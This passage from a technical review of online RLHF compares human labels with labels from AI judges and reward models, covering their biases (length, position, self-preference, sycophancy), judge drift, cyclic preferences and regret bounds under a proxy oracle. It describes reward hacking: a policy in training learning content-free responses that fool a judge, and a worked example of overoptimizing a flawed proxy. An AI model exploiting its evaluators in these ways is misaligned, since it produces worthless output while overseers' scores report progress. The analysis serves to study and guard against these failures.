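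The conjecture is plausible, and it would explain why pseudo-labels did so well in Xiong and colleagues' simulation. But it is about how hard judging is, and a labeller may judge easily and consistently by a standard that people don't share. The validity of a proof doesn't depend on who checks it, but there is no such external fact about whether an explanation suits a six-year-old. There, the labeller's preferences need to match those of the people concerned, and the only way to find out whether they do is to ask those people.

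### An experiment with human raters

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains policies with an AI judge and evaluates them with both a model and human raters. The policy is the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the judge is the largest. The judge labels each pair of responses in both orders and the algorithm averages the results, because a judge may favour whichever response comes first. The automatic evaluation uses a different model, Gemini Pro, to reduce the risk of favouring a policy that has merely learned its labeller's preferences. In the human evaluation, three raters score the finished policies' responses from 1 to 5 and pick the best.

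The main comparison sets online DPO, with labels from the AI judge, against offline DPO, with preferences that humans had given beforehand.

| Task | Raters preferred online DPO | Tie | Raters preferred offline DPO | Mean quality, online and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
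| Harmlessness | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 and 3.57 |

So people preferred the policy that had learned from an AI judge to the one that had learned from people. The online policies wrote longer responses, which human raters tend to like, but when Guo and colleagues sorted the summaries into six groups by length, online DPO still had higher quality scores at a given length. Gemini Pro, the automatic evaluator, gave online DPO an 82 per cent win rate over offline DPO on the summaries. The human raters' figure was close, at least for a difference this large, at 78 per cent if a tie counts as half a win.

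The two policies differ both in who labelled the responses and in when, since only one got labels on its own fresh responses. The comparison therefore does not establish that AI labels are better than human ones. It lacks a third policy, trained by online DPO with human labels. Guo and colleagues considered this prohibitively expensive, and their figures support this, since the policy's behaviour changed visibly only after about 2,000 training steps, or 256,000 labelled samples.

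A further experiment helps a little to separate the two differences. Guo and colleagues repeated the online training on summaries with a smaller judge, the same size as the policy. Human raters gave the result a mean quality of 3.41, against 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for ordinary RLHF, both of which had learned from human preferences. Fresh labels from a weak judge were therefore no better than old human ones, and the large gain needed both fresh labels and a strong judge.

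A weak judge can still be of use to a stronger policy. When the smallest PaLM 2 labelled helpfulness comparisons for the next size up, the policy beat its own starting point 77 per cent of the time and offline DPO 59 per cent of the time. That supports the idea that judging is easier than writing. With the largest PaLM 2 as judge the figures were 92 and 89 per cent. (Gemini Pro did the scoring here, not people.)

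Guo and colleagues also changed the judge's instructions so that its standard deliberately differed from the human raters'. They told it to prefer responses that were helpful and short, or helpful and very short. Average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90 with the first instruction and 40 with the second. Quality scores from human raters fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26, compared with 3.19 for the starting model. In every case, the labels followed the instructions and the algorithm learned from them successfully. If the judge with the strictest instructions had also done the evaluation, the 40-token policy might well have scored highest.

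He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, keep the AI judge but ask it for a score instead of a choice, arguing that a choice discards information about how much better one response is. They report that the scores agree with human judgements more often than the choices do, and that the resulting policies beat those of Guo and colleagues' method in evaluations by GPT-4-Turbo. This agreement is some evidence that the judge is reliable, but training can move the policy to responses unlike those used to measure agreement, so people still need to check the policy's own responses.

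Among the experiments set out below, only Guo and colleagues' report scores that human raters gave to the trained policies.

| Experiment | Who labelled during training | Who evaluated the policy | Did people rate the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, 3B model | UltraRM-13B; for RSO, a reward model trained on its labels | UltraRM-13B, and GPT-4 on 100 prompts per test set | No |
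| Xiong and colleagues, 7B model | UltraRM-13B | GPT-4, through AlpacaEval-2 | No |
| *Efficient Exploration at Scale* | Reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same reward model | No |
| Dong and colleagues | Their own reward model; UltraRM-13B in one comparison | Chat benchmarks and academic tests | Informally, on some random prompts, with no figures |
| Guo and colleagues | PaLM 2 as AI judge, in three sizes | Gemini Pro, PaLM 2 and human raters | Yes, three raters |

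## How labels from reward models and AI judges differ from human labels

### How each produces a label

A reward model scores each of the two responses separately, and the experimenter turns the scores into a label. In training, Dong and colleagues always pick the response with the higher score, which gives a *hard label*. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* instead picks the winner at random, using the Bradley–Terry probability given by the scores, which gives a *sampled label*.

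An AI judge reads both responses together, and their order can affect its verdict, so careful experimenters ask it twice, once in each order, as Guo and colleagues did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping a verdict only if the judge picks the same response both times, and recording a tie otherwise. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the probability that the judge gives to each response's identifier as the next token, and averages it over the two orders. The result is a *soft label*, a number such as 0.7, which keeps more of the judge's answer than a binary verdict does. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), methods that trained directly on soft labels consistently beat methods that used only the binary version, with larger gains on datasets that had many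 moderately confident labels.

### Hard labels and runaway reward gaps

If a hundred labels are sampled for the two explanations of the blue sky, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.4, about 62 favour the better one, whereas all hundred would if the labels were hard. Both methods put the explanations in the right order, but hard labels carry no information about the size of the gap between the rewards, because a gap of 0.01 produces the same label as a gap of 3.

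Training fits the gap d that makes the labels most probable. Each label for the better response adds a loss of −log σ(d), and each label for the worse one adds −log σ(−d). If 62 of 100 labels favor the better response, the average loss is lowest at a d of about 0.5, the true gap. If all 100 favor it, the average loss is −log σ(d), which is 0.47 at d = 0.5, 0.05 at d = 3 and 0.007 at d = 5. This loss keeps falling as d grows, so no finite gap fits best.

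A larger fitted gap has the same effect on the policy as a smaller β, because the Gibbs policy depends on the gap divided by β. With β = 1, the true gap should raise the probability of the better response from 20 to 29 per cent. A fitted gap of 5 raises it to 97 per cent, as the true gap would with β = 0.1. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that as the fitted gap grows without bound, the probability of the losing response approaches zero, whatever the weight on the KL penalty.

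Real runs stop well short of that limit because training lasts a finite number of steps and one network has to fit all the pairs at once, and theorists usually cap the rewards. Most pairs get only one human label, so human labels are also one-sided on any single pair. But across many similar pairs, some human labels go the other way, which keeps the fitted gap smaller. Hard labels from a consistent model don't vary in this way, so they don't hold the gap down. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists preference probabilities that converge to 1 among the common failures of Bradley–Terry reward models. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), DPO is more prone to this problem because it leaves out the separately trained reward model, which has a restraining effect.

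Identity preference optimization (IPO) avoids the unbounded gap by changing the objective to the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed opponent, minus the usual KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so perfectly consistent labels can't overwhelm the penalty, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes when comparing IPO with DPO. But *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO's training loss controls only the ratio between the two labelled responses, so their combined probability can still move far from the reference policy.

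### Agreement with people

A model's rate of agreement with people is hard to interpret, even against the natural baseline of how often people agree with one another. Suppose every rater is a human oracle. Two of them judging the blue-sky pair independently agree only 53 per cent of the time. A model that has the true rewards and always picks the better response agrees with one rater 62 per cent of the time, and with the majority of three raters 68 per cent of the time. So a model can beat the human baseline just by being consistent, and even a model with no oracle error can have an agreement rate that looks poor.

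In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who compared arguments for persuasiveness agreed with each other on 56 per cent of pairs, while an AI judge matched their majority vote on 72 per cent. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three raters judge each of 400 comparisons of dementia-care dialogue, and the AI judge matched the majority on 81.3 per cent. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on 75.3 per cent of overall preferences in research assistance, in a sample of only 100. Single votes are harder to match than majority votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on nearly 2,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two chatbots' answers, and the best judge agreed with 74.2 per cent.

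None of these figures separates noise in the human labels from errors in the judge. The difference matters for training because noise averages out over enough people, while a judge tends to repeat its errors when asked again. Yang and colleagues sampled several votes from the same judge, with enough randomness for the votes to differ, and measured the correlation between their errors, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent.

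Combining different judges has limited benefit because they also share errors. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a set of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, the pooled votes of eight judges did worse than a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences. The shared error is part of δ, the oracle error, and collecting more labels from the same source does not remove it.

Human labels aren't always more reliable than an AI judge's, and a developer can't assume that either is better without checking the task. On one of Yang and colleagues' datasets, a set of graded answers to technical questions, the best judge's agreement with the labels was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while people's was 0.56. On PandaLM, a general set of comparisons, people reached 0.92 and the best judge 0.75.

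### Length and style

A labeller has a *length bias* if the length of a response affects its label independently of quality. The usual assumption that models favour long answers is no longer safe. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. In one condition the correct solution is concise, and in the other it is a wordy rewrite two or three times as long. A model without a length bias should do equally well in both.

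| Reward model | Correct choices when the correct solution is concise | Correct choices when it is wordy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, has the usual bias toward longer solutions. The other four favor shorter ones, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy is close to chance when the correct solution is wordy. Perhaps developers overcorrected, or concise solutions were better in the newer models' training data. Either way, a length penalty designed for DeBERTa would make the other four worse.

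The verbosity bias of AI judges depends on how strong the judge is. Yang and colleagues added a fixed piece of harmless padding to responses and measured a bias of 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) covers fifteen judges and reports a strong preference for elaborate answers in cheap judges and none in frontier ones.

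*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that people, too, tend to choose the longer response in preference datasets, and that length is a dominant stylistic influence on crowdsourced votes. A reward model's rate of agreement with human labels can't show whether this preference is a mistake. If users really do like longer answers, the preference is part of r*, and the oracle error is only the difference between how much the reward model rewards length and how much users value it. If instead the raters were in a hurry and took length for thoroughness, the human labels are wrong too, and a model that reproduces them perfectly repeats the mistake.

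To study how model and human preferences differ, *BiasReducer* (2026) selects pairs in which humans rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that favors length and formatting will get these pairs wrong. The paper also tests for *sycophancy*, a preference for responses that agree with the user. These biases are linked, and *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting for length alone can cause training to push the model toward sycophancy and displays of confidence instead.

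### The order of the responses

*Position bias* is a preference for whichever response comes first, or second, in the judge's prompt. A reward model that scores responses separately can't have it, since it never sees an order. One can describe the bias by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard extension that *DIAL* (2026) applies to AI judges:

P(first beats second) = σ(r̂(first) − r̂(second) + c).

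Suppose a judge leans towards the second response, with c = −0.5. If the better explanation of the blue sky comes first, the bias cancels its advantage and it wins half the time. If it comes second, it wins 73 per cent of the time. The average is 62 per cent, almost the same as without the bias, so averaging over both orders works well when the judge supplies probabilities. If the judge gives hard verdicts and the experimenter turns inconsistent ones into ties, every pair with a gap under 0.5 becomes a tie, and the learner gets no information about which of two fairly similar responses is better.

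Showing each pair once in random order takes less compute and turns the bias into noise. A fixed order is the worst option. If the code always put the current policy's response first and the reference policy's second, this judge's bias would lower the current policy's reward by half a point in every comparison.

Position bias varies widely between judges. In Yang and colleagues' tests on LLMBar, swapping the two responses reversed 32 per cent of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts and between 11.7 and 14.7 per cent of the MiniMax judges'. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined the direction of the bias in comparisons of summaries. Of Claude-Haiku-4.5's 908 order-dependent verdicts, 87 per cent consistently favoured the second summary and only one consistently favoured the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such verdicts, of which 48 per cent favoured the second position, 27 per cent favoured the first,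 and the rest followed neither pattern. Two samples from the same well-trained policy are often close in quality, which is when position bias is strongest, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

### Preference for a model's own outputs

A judge that gives its own answers high marks may simply write good answers, so researchers need an independent measure of quality to identify *self-preference*. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted "gold" judgment from the judge's score for its own response. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) takes cases where the judge's own answer is poor and measures how much more often the judge favours it than a similarly poor answer from another model. This comparison also accounts for a judge's tendency to be unsure about questions it can't answer well.

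*UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers on Arena-Hard, and found differences from −38 to +90 per cent, so some judges underrate their own answers. This measure treats the other judges' ratings as the standard, but those judges may also favour particular models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines how judges rate answers from other models in the same family, which may share the judge's style.

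An AI judge's bias towards writing like its own may do less harm in online RLHF than in a comparison of different companies' chatbots. Both responses usually come from versions of the same policy, so the judge tends to favour them about equally and the bias largely cancels. If one response sounds more like the judge than the other, the bias doesn't cancel, and training rewards the policy for writing more like the judge, whether or not users like that style.

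### Inputs that fool a judge

AI judges sometimes approve responses that have no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question and a correct reference answer, and asked whether a response matched the reference. The response was only a colon, a blank space or a phrase such as "Thought process:". On one benchmark, LLaMA3-70B accepted such responses 66 per cent of the time on average, and Claude-4 accepted them 0.7 per cent of the time. Grading against a reference is a different task from choosing between two responses, so these rates don't carry over to preference labels. They do show a kind of error that ordinary agreement tests are likely to miss, because human-written or carefully sampled test responses seldom lack content. Zhao and colleagues noticed the problem only when a policy in training began to produce such responses.

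### Changes between judge versions

An experimenter who uses a judge through a company's API may get inconsistent labels when the company updates the model. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Changing the version replaced between 37 and 59 per cent of the proposals in the top 30 per cent. Mistral-Small 3.2 was the worst case, giving 93 per cent of the proposals the same score even though it wrote a specific assessment of each one. A labeller that compared responses by such scores would call most pairs ties.

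Newer versions of AI judges weren't consistently harsher or better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that agreement with human essay scores clearly changed in four of five version updates, and that two successive updates of the same model family changed it in opposite directions. The study measured scores rather than pairwise preferences, but there is no obvious reason why comparisons would be unaffected. If an online run continues across such an update, the learner is trained on labels from two different functions and cannot detect the change.

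Even an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people when the material it judges changes. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this *judge drift*. That work is about deployed systems, where users and policies change, but online RLHF creates the same condition because each update is meant to change what the model writes.

### When judgments form a cycle

A judge with the wrong reward function could make all the errors described so far, but some judgments don't fit any reward function. Suppose a judge compares explanations by accuracy, clarity and brevity, and picks whichever wins on two of the three. From best to worst, three explanations rank a, b, c on accuracy, b, c, a on clarity, and c, a, b on brevity. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a.

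The judge here follows a sensible rule, and people can produce the same cycle. If three raters each hold a different one of these orders, each rater is consistent, but the majority prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. A rater drawn at random would agree with the majority on any one of those pairs two times in three. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of labels on the three pairs gives all three responses the same reward. If the algorithm compares a with b more often than the other pairs, a's fitted reward rises above b's, so the reward partly reflects how often the algorithm compares each pair.

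Cycles are fairly rare in recent measurements, but the rates differ by judge. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions and found cycle rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 for Llama-4 and 15.3 for Gemini-2.5. For summaries, *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found average rates between 0.8 and 4.1 per cent, with the cycles concentrated in a few documents. In Xu and colleagues' tests of two older judges, GPT-4-Turbo had the most cycles when the three competing models were of similar quality.

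A judge with a proper reward function and some randomness will occasionally produce a cycle by accident. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) assumes that most cycles arise this way and can be repaired. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this assumption. Under Bradley–Terry, if i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, then i must beat k at a rate no lower than the higher of those two. The models' preferences broke this rule more often than sampling noise could explain, for every combination of model and dataset. However, the published example uses moral dilemmas, so it's unclear how much of the effect would remain in comparisons of chatbot answers.

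Where no reward function exists, the general preference model still gives a probability P(a beats b) for each pair, but "the best response" may not exist. In the cycle, the best reply to an opponent who always writes b is a, and the best reply to one who always writes a is c. IPO settles the matter by fixing the opponent. If the opponent's policy is μ, the optimal policy is

π(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x) exp(P(a beats μ)/β),

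where P(a beats μ) is a's average chance of beating a response from μ. This has the same form as the Gibbs policy, with a win rate in place of the reward, and a different μ leads to a different answer.

Alternatively, the opponent can be trained too. Each of the two policies is then trained to win comparisons against the other, subject to its own KL penalty. The target is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither policy can do better by changing alone. In the symmetric cycle, if the reference policy writes each explanation a third of the time, the equilibrium is for both policies to do the same. Every response then wins half its comparisons on average, so neither policy gains by switching. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that an online version of IPO is equivalent to an algorithm designed to find such equilibria.

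An equilibrium policy avoids the need to force cyclic preferences into a ranking. But it doesn't correct for differences between the judge's preferences and people's, because the game uses the judge's preference probabilities. If the judge favors padded responses, the equilibrium policy will produce too much padding.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most of which ask the model to find the one good response among four, where guessing would score 25 per cent. The best model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on prompts with precise instructions, such as a request to avoid the letter u. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 as a judge, so a specialised reward model can outscore a far more capable general model.

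The benchmark score predicts how well a reward model picks the best of several responses, but it is a weaker guide to how well the model works in training. Malik and colleagues generated sixteen responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Across 113 reward models, the results had a correlation of 0.87 with benchmark scores. They also used 17 of the reward models in PPO, a common algorithm that trains the policy directly on scores. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some top scorers did markedly worse because they came from a different base model than the policy or were trained on different kinds of prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated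 with worse RLHF results.

Accuracy doesn't measure how errors are distributed. Two labellers may each get a tenth of the labels wrong, one at random and the other whenever a response flatters the user. Random errors mainly slow learning down, while the second labeller's errors train the policy to flatter. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model scores the responses it ranks. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that this can matter more than the ranking. They measure it by the *reward variance*, which is the variance of the reward over responses the policy is likely to write. If it is very small, the objective is almost flat around the current policy, and policy-gradient methods such as PPO make little progress. As the variance shrinks, the time needed to gain a given amount of reward grows at least in proportion to the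 inverse cube root of the variance, however accurate the ranking.

They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, treating the scores of a reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. One substitute reward model ranked every pair as ArmoRM did but with smaller differences in reward. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on substitutes that ranked only about 60 to 66 per cent of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly. For the first couple of epochs, training on a less accurate substitute raised the true reward more than training on ArmoRM itself. This advantage disappeared with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under the substitutes and sometimes fell.

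The policies that Razin and colleagues study learn from scores, so the result applies only in part to labels. Shrinking the gaps between scores doesn't change hard labels, because the higher score still wins, and the perfectly accurate model would give perfect hard labels. Smaller gaps do affect sampled labels. If the blue-sky gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, the better response wins 51 per cent of comparisons instead of 62. The learner would then need about a hundred times as many labels to establish which response is better with the same confidence.

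Another of their findings applies to both kinds of labeller. They trained one reward model only on the policy's responses and another only on responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. On UltraFeedback pairs, the first model was right 63.0 per cent of the time and the second 76.2 per cent. On pairs from the policy, the first was right 66.0 per cent of the time and the second 58.7 per cent. Training with reward models that, like the second, did better on the public dataset but worse on the policy's responses tended to raise the proxy reward without raising the true one. A developer who chose a labeller by its accuracy on the public dataset would have chosen the second model.

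## What a regret guarantee proves when a model gives the labels

A regret theorem uses one reward function, r*, both to generate the labels and to define the regret. A run with a proxy oracle has a second reward function, r̂, so anyone applying the theorem to it has to decide whether the theorem's r* stands for the run's r* or for r̂.

### How fast regret grows

In the older guarantees, regret grows as √T, where T is the number of rounds. Xiong and colleagues state their guarantee as a number of labels instead. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and the response. About d²/(γ²s²) labeled comparisons are then enough for at least one policy in the run to come within s of the best achievable value. Halving s therefore takes four times as many labels. The same is true for a learner with √T regret, because its average shortfall falls as 1/√T.

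The constant γ is 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)), where B limits the size of the weights and therefore of the rewards. For B = 1 the factor 1/γ² is about 26, and for B = 5 it is about 23,000. The bound gets so much worse because the better response in a very uneven pair almost always wins, so the label carries little information about how uneven the pair is. (The theorem guarantees only that a good policy turns up somewhere in the run. The algorithm picks it out with a validation set, and someone has to supply the scores for that too.)

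Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first regret bound that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds T and doesn't require the data to cover the possible responses well from the start. Their learner sees noisy numerical rewards, and they expect known techniques from dueling bandits to extend the result to comparisons. After 10,000 rounds, log T is about 9 and the earlier rate, √T, is 100, so the improvement is large if the constants are similar.

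| Result | What the learner observes | How it explores | Guarantee, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Comparisons | A second policy, chosen where the reward is most uncertain | Shortfall s after d²/(γ²s²) labels, ignoring logarithms |
| Zhao, Ye and colleagues | Noisy rewards | A bonus for uncertain responses | Regret (1/β) D log(NT) |
| Wu and colleagues | Comparisons, general preference model | No deliberate exploration | Regret e^(1/β) D log(NT) |
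| Wang and colleagues | Noisy rewards, with an extension to comparisons | No deliberate exploration | Regret (1/β) e^(2/β) log T log(NT), for noisy rewards |

Here N is the number of candidate functions the learner chooses from. D is the *eluder dimension*, roughly the number of times an estimate that fits all the data seen so far can still predict new data badly.

The KL penalty makes the faster rate possible. Without it, the best policy for an estimated reward always produces the top-scoring response, and a small error in the estimate can switch the policy from one response to another. The loss is then proportional to the error. With the penalty, the policy changes smoothly as the estimate changes, and the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error, because a smooth function is nearly flat close to its peak.

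*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a lemma that makes this exact. If a policy is optimal for a wrong reward r, its shortfall is at most 1/β times the mean squared difference between r and r*, taken over responses from a policy that is optimal for some blend of the two rewards. The squared estimation error after t rounds is of the order of 1/t, so its sum over T rounds grows like log T, whereas the error itself is of the order of 1/√t and its sum grows like √T.

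Some of the algorithms in the table don't explore deliberately, and Wu and colleagues explain why they don't need to. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that is optimal for some reward writes each response at least e^(−1/β) times as often as the reference policy does, so it keeps sampling every response the reference policy can produce. This argument puts an exponential factor in the regret bound. At β = 0.1, e^(1/β) is about 22,000 and e^(2/β) is about 485 million, so these theorems put no useful limit on the regret of a run of 200,000 comparisons. Wang and colleagues find that greedy sampling has the better bound when the KL penalty is strong, and deliberate exploration has the better bound when the penalty is weak.

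### From proxy regret to human regret

The proofs of all four results need the feedback to come from the function that defines the regret, but they don't need that function to describe people. Suppose a fixed proxy oracle with reward r̂ draws each label at random with its Bradley–Terry probability, and r̂ is among the functions that the learner can fit. Then the theorems for comparisons hold with r̂ written in place of r*, and they bound the proxy regret. (Wu and colleagues' theorem carries over even to a judge whose preferences form cycles, with the judge's own probabilities in place of people's.)

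Even this guarantee can fail in practice. Hard labels don't follow Bradley–Terry probabilities, a judge that its maker updates during the run isn't fixed, and a small learner may be unable to represent the reward function of a much larger oracle. If the assumptions do hold, the learner's policy approaches π_r̂, the policy that is optimal for r̂, and the human regret depends on how good that policy is under r*.

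The identity of Xiong and colleagues measures this. For any policy π,

J_{r*}(π_{r*}) − J_{r*}(π) = β KL(π‖π_{r*}).

(To derive it, solve the Gibbs formula for r* and put the result into the objective.) Setting π = π_r̂ gives the *regret floor*, the human regret per round that remains once the proxy regret per round has gone to zero:

F = β KL(π_r̂‖π_{r*}).

It is zero only if the two optimal policies are the same, which requires that the oracle error δ does not vary between responses to the same prompt.

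The human regret over a whole run follows with a little more work. Let s_t now be the learner's proxy shortfall in round t. Since r* = r̂ − δ, the human shortfall in the same round is

F + s_t + E_{π_t}[δ] − E_{π_r̂}[δ].

The last two terms cancel as π_t approaches π_r̂. If δ never exceeds ε in either direction, then Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far averages can differ under two distributions with a given KL divergence, keeps their difference within ε√(2s_t/β). Summing over T rounds, with S for the total proxy regret, puts the human regret within

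S + ε√(2ST/β)

of F·T. If S grows like log T, this whole correction grows no faster than about √(T log T), while F·T grows linearly. A floor of 0.07 costs about 700 over 10,000 rounds, however good the algorithm. A faster rate makes S smaller and does nothing to F, so the learner only reaches the floor sooner.

### How high the floor can be

Suppose we can subtract a constant from δ for each prompt so that the result is at most ε in absolute value for every response. Then the floor F is at most the smaller of 2ε and ε²/(2β).

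The first part needs only a rearrangement of F:

F = E_{π_r̂}[δ] − E_{π_{r*}}[δ] + [J_r̂(π_{r*}) − J_r̂(π_r̂)].

The bracket can't be positive, because π_r̂ is the best policy for r̂. Each of the other two terms is at most ε, so the total is at most 2ε.

For the second part, fix a prompt and move from r* to r̂ gradually. Let π_u be the optimal policy for the reward r* + uδ, with u going from 0 to 1, and define

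φ(u) = log E_{π_{r*}}[exp(uδ/β)].

Differentiating once gives φ′(u) = E_{π_u}[δ]/β, and differentiating again gives φ″(u) = Var_{π_u}(δ)/β². By the Gibbs formula, log(π_r̂/π_{r*}) equals δ/β − φ(1), so the KL divergence of π_r̂ from π_{r*} is φ′(1) − φ(1). Integration by parts turns this into the integral of uφ″(u), and so

F = (1/β) ∫₀¹ u Var_{π_u}(δ) du.

A quantity that stays between −ε and ε has a variance of at most ε², and u integrates to ½. That gives ε²/(2β), and averaging over prompts doesn't change the bound. (The lemma in Zhao, Ji and colleagues' paper leads to ε²/β, twice as much.)

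The squared bound is the smaller of the two when ε is below 4β, and it is reassuring for small errors. In the earlier example of two explanations of the blue sky, with β = 0.1, if the proxy oracle gives the worse explanation 0.5 instead of 0.4, then ε is 0.05 after centring and the bound is 0.0125. The actual floor is 0.0024, so the learner loses about 2.4 over a thousand rounds because of the oracle's mistake, while a learner that never improved would lose about 240.

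The same error causes more regret as β falls, and the amount also depends heavily on which responses the error affects. The integral adds up the variance of δ under the policies between π_{r*} and π_r̂, so errors on responses that none of these policies would generate add no regret. But π_r̂ is one of these policies, and it gives extra probability to the responses that r̂ overrates.

### An example with three responses

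Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. People give A a reward of 1, B a reward of 0.5 and C, which is useless, a reward of 0. The proxy oracle gives A and B the same rewards as people do, but gives C a reward of 2. The reference policy generates A and B 49 per cent of the time each, and C 2 per cent of the time.

| Policy | Probability of A, B, C | Mean r* | Mean r̂ | Regret floor | Shortfall of π_ref at this β | Pairs ordered differently |
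|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.735 | 0.775 | – | – | 4% |
| Optimal for r̂, β = 1 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.06 | 0.759 | 0.888 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 12% |
| Optimal for r̂, β = 0.5 | 0.60, 0.22, 0.18 | 0.709 | 1.070 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 30% |
| Optimal for r̂, β = 0.25 | 0.30, 0.04, 0.66 | 0.317 | 1.642 | 1.05 | 0.12 | 45% |

The mean proxy reward keeps rising as β falls, while the mean true reward rises a little and then collapses. Every policy in the table is the exact optimum for r̂, so this overoptimization involves no estimation error, and more labels from this oracle would not have helped.

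At β = 1, training raises the mean true reward by 0.024. But the objective also subtracts a penalty for KL divergence. With that penalty included, the objective, measured with people's true reward, is 0.698 for the trained policy and 0.735 for the reference policy. By the developer's own objective, training on these labels was a mistake at all three values of β. At β = 0.25, the floor is nearly nine times what the developer would lose by not training.

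The word "floor" may be misleading, because human regret per round settles at this level but can approach it from below. With β = 0.25, a learner that starts from the reference policy has a human shortfall of 0.12 in its first round and ends up near 1.05, while its proxy regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The last column gives the chance that r* and r̂ rank two independent responses from the policy differently. (Pairs of identical responses count as agreement. Without them, the 4 per cent becomes 8 and the 45 per cent becomes 95.) A developer who checked the oracle against people on the reference policy's responses would find 96 per cent agreement and might well be satisfied, but the same check on the last policy's responses would show 55 per cent.

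An error of the same size in the other direction is almost harmless. If the oracle gives C a reward of −2 instead of 2, the floor at β = 0.25 is under 0.0002, because the policy only stops writing a response that it would rarely have written anyway. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove more generally that if the substitute reward never exceeds the true one, the squared errors count only in proportion to how often π_{r*} would write each response. They use this result to justify deliberately pessimistic reward estimates in offline learning.

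The choice of penalty also matters. Under the KL penalty, a response's probability relative to the reference policy grows exponentially with its reward. Zhao, Ji and colleagues also study penalties that penalize large departures more heavily, such as one based on the χ²-divergence, which makes the relative probability grow only linearly. They show that under these penalties the shortfall is at most the mean squared error under the reference policy, divided by β and by a constant that describes how sharply the penalty curves. In the example, C makes up only 2 per cent of that average.

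If the penalty is instead χ², defined as half the mean squared change in the probability ratio, and β is still 0.25, the proxy-optimal policy produces C 12 per cent of the time instead of 66. The mean true reward is 0.884 and the floor is 0.14. The two penalties use different units, so equal values of β don't mean equally strong optimization. The χ² policy's score on its own objective is still slightly below the reference policy's, at 0.725 against 0.735.

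### Guarantees that allow for wrong labels

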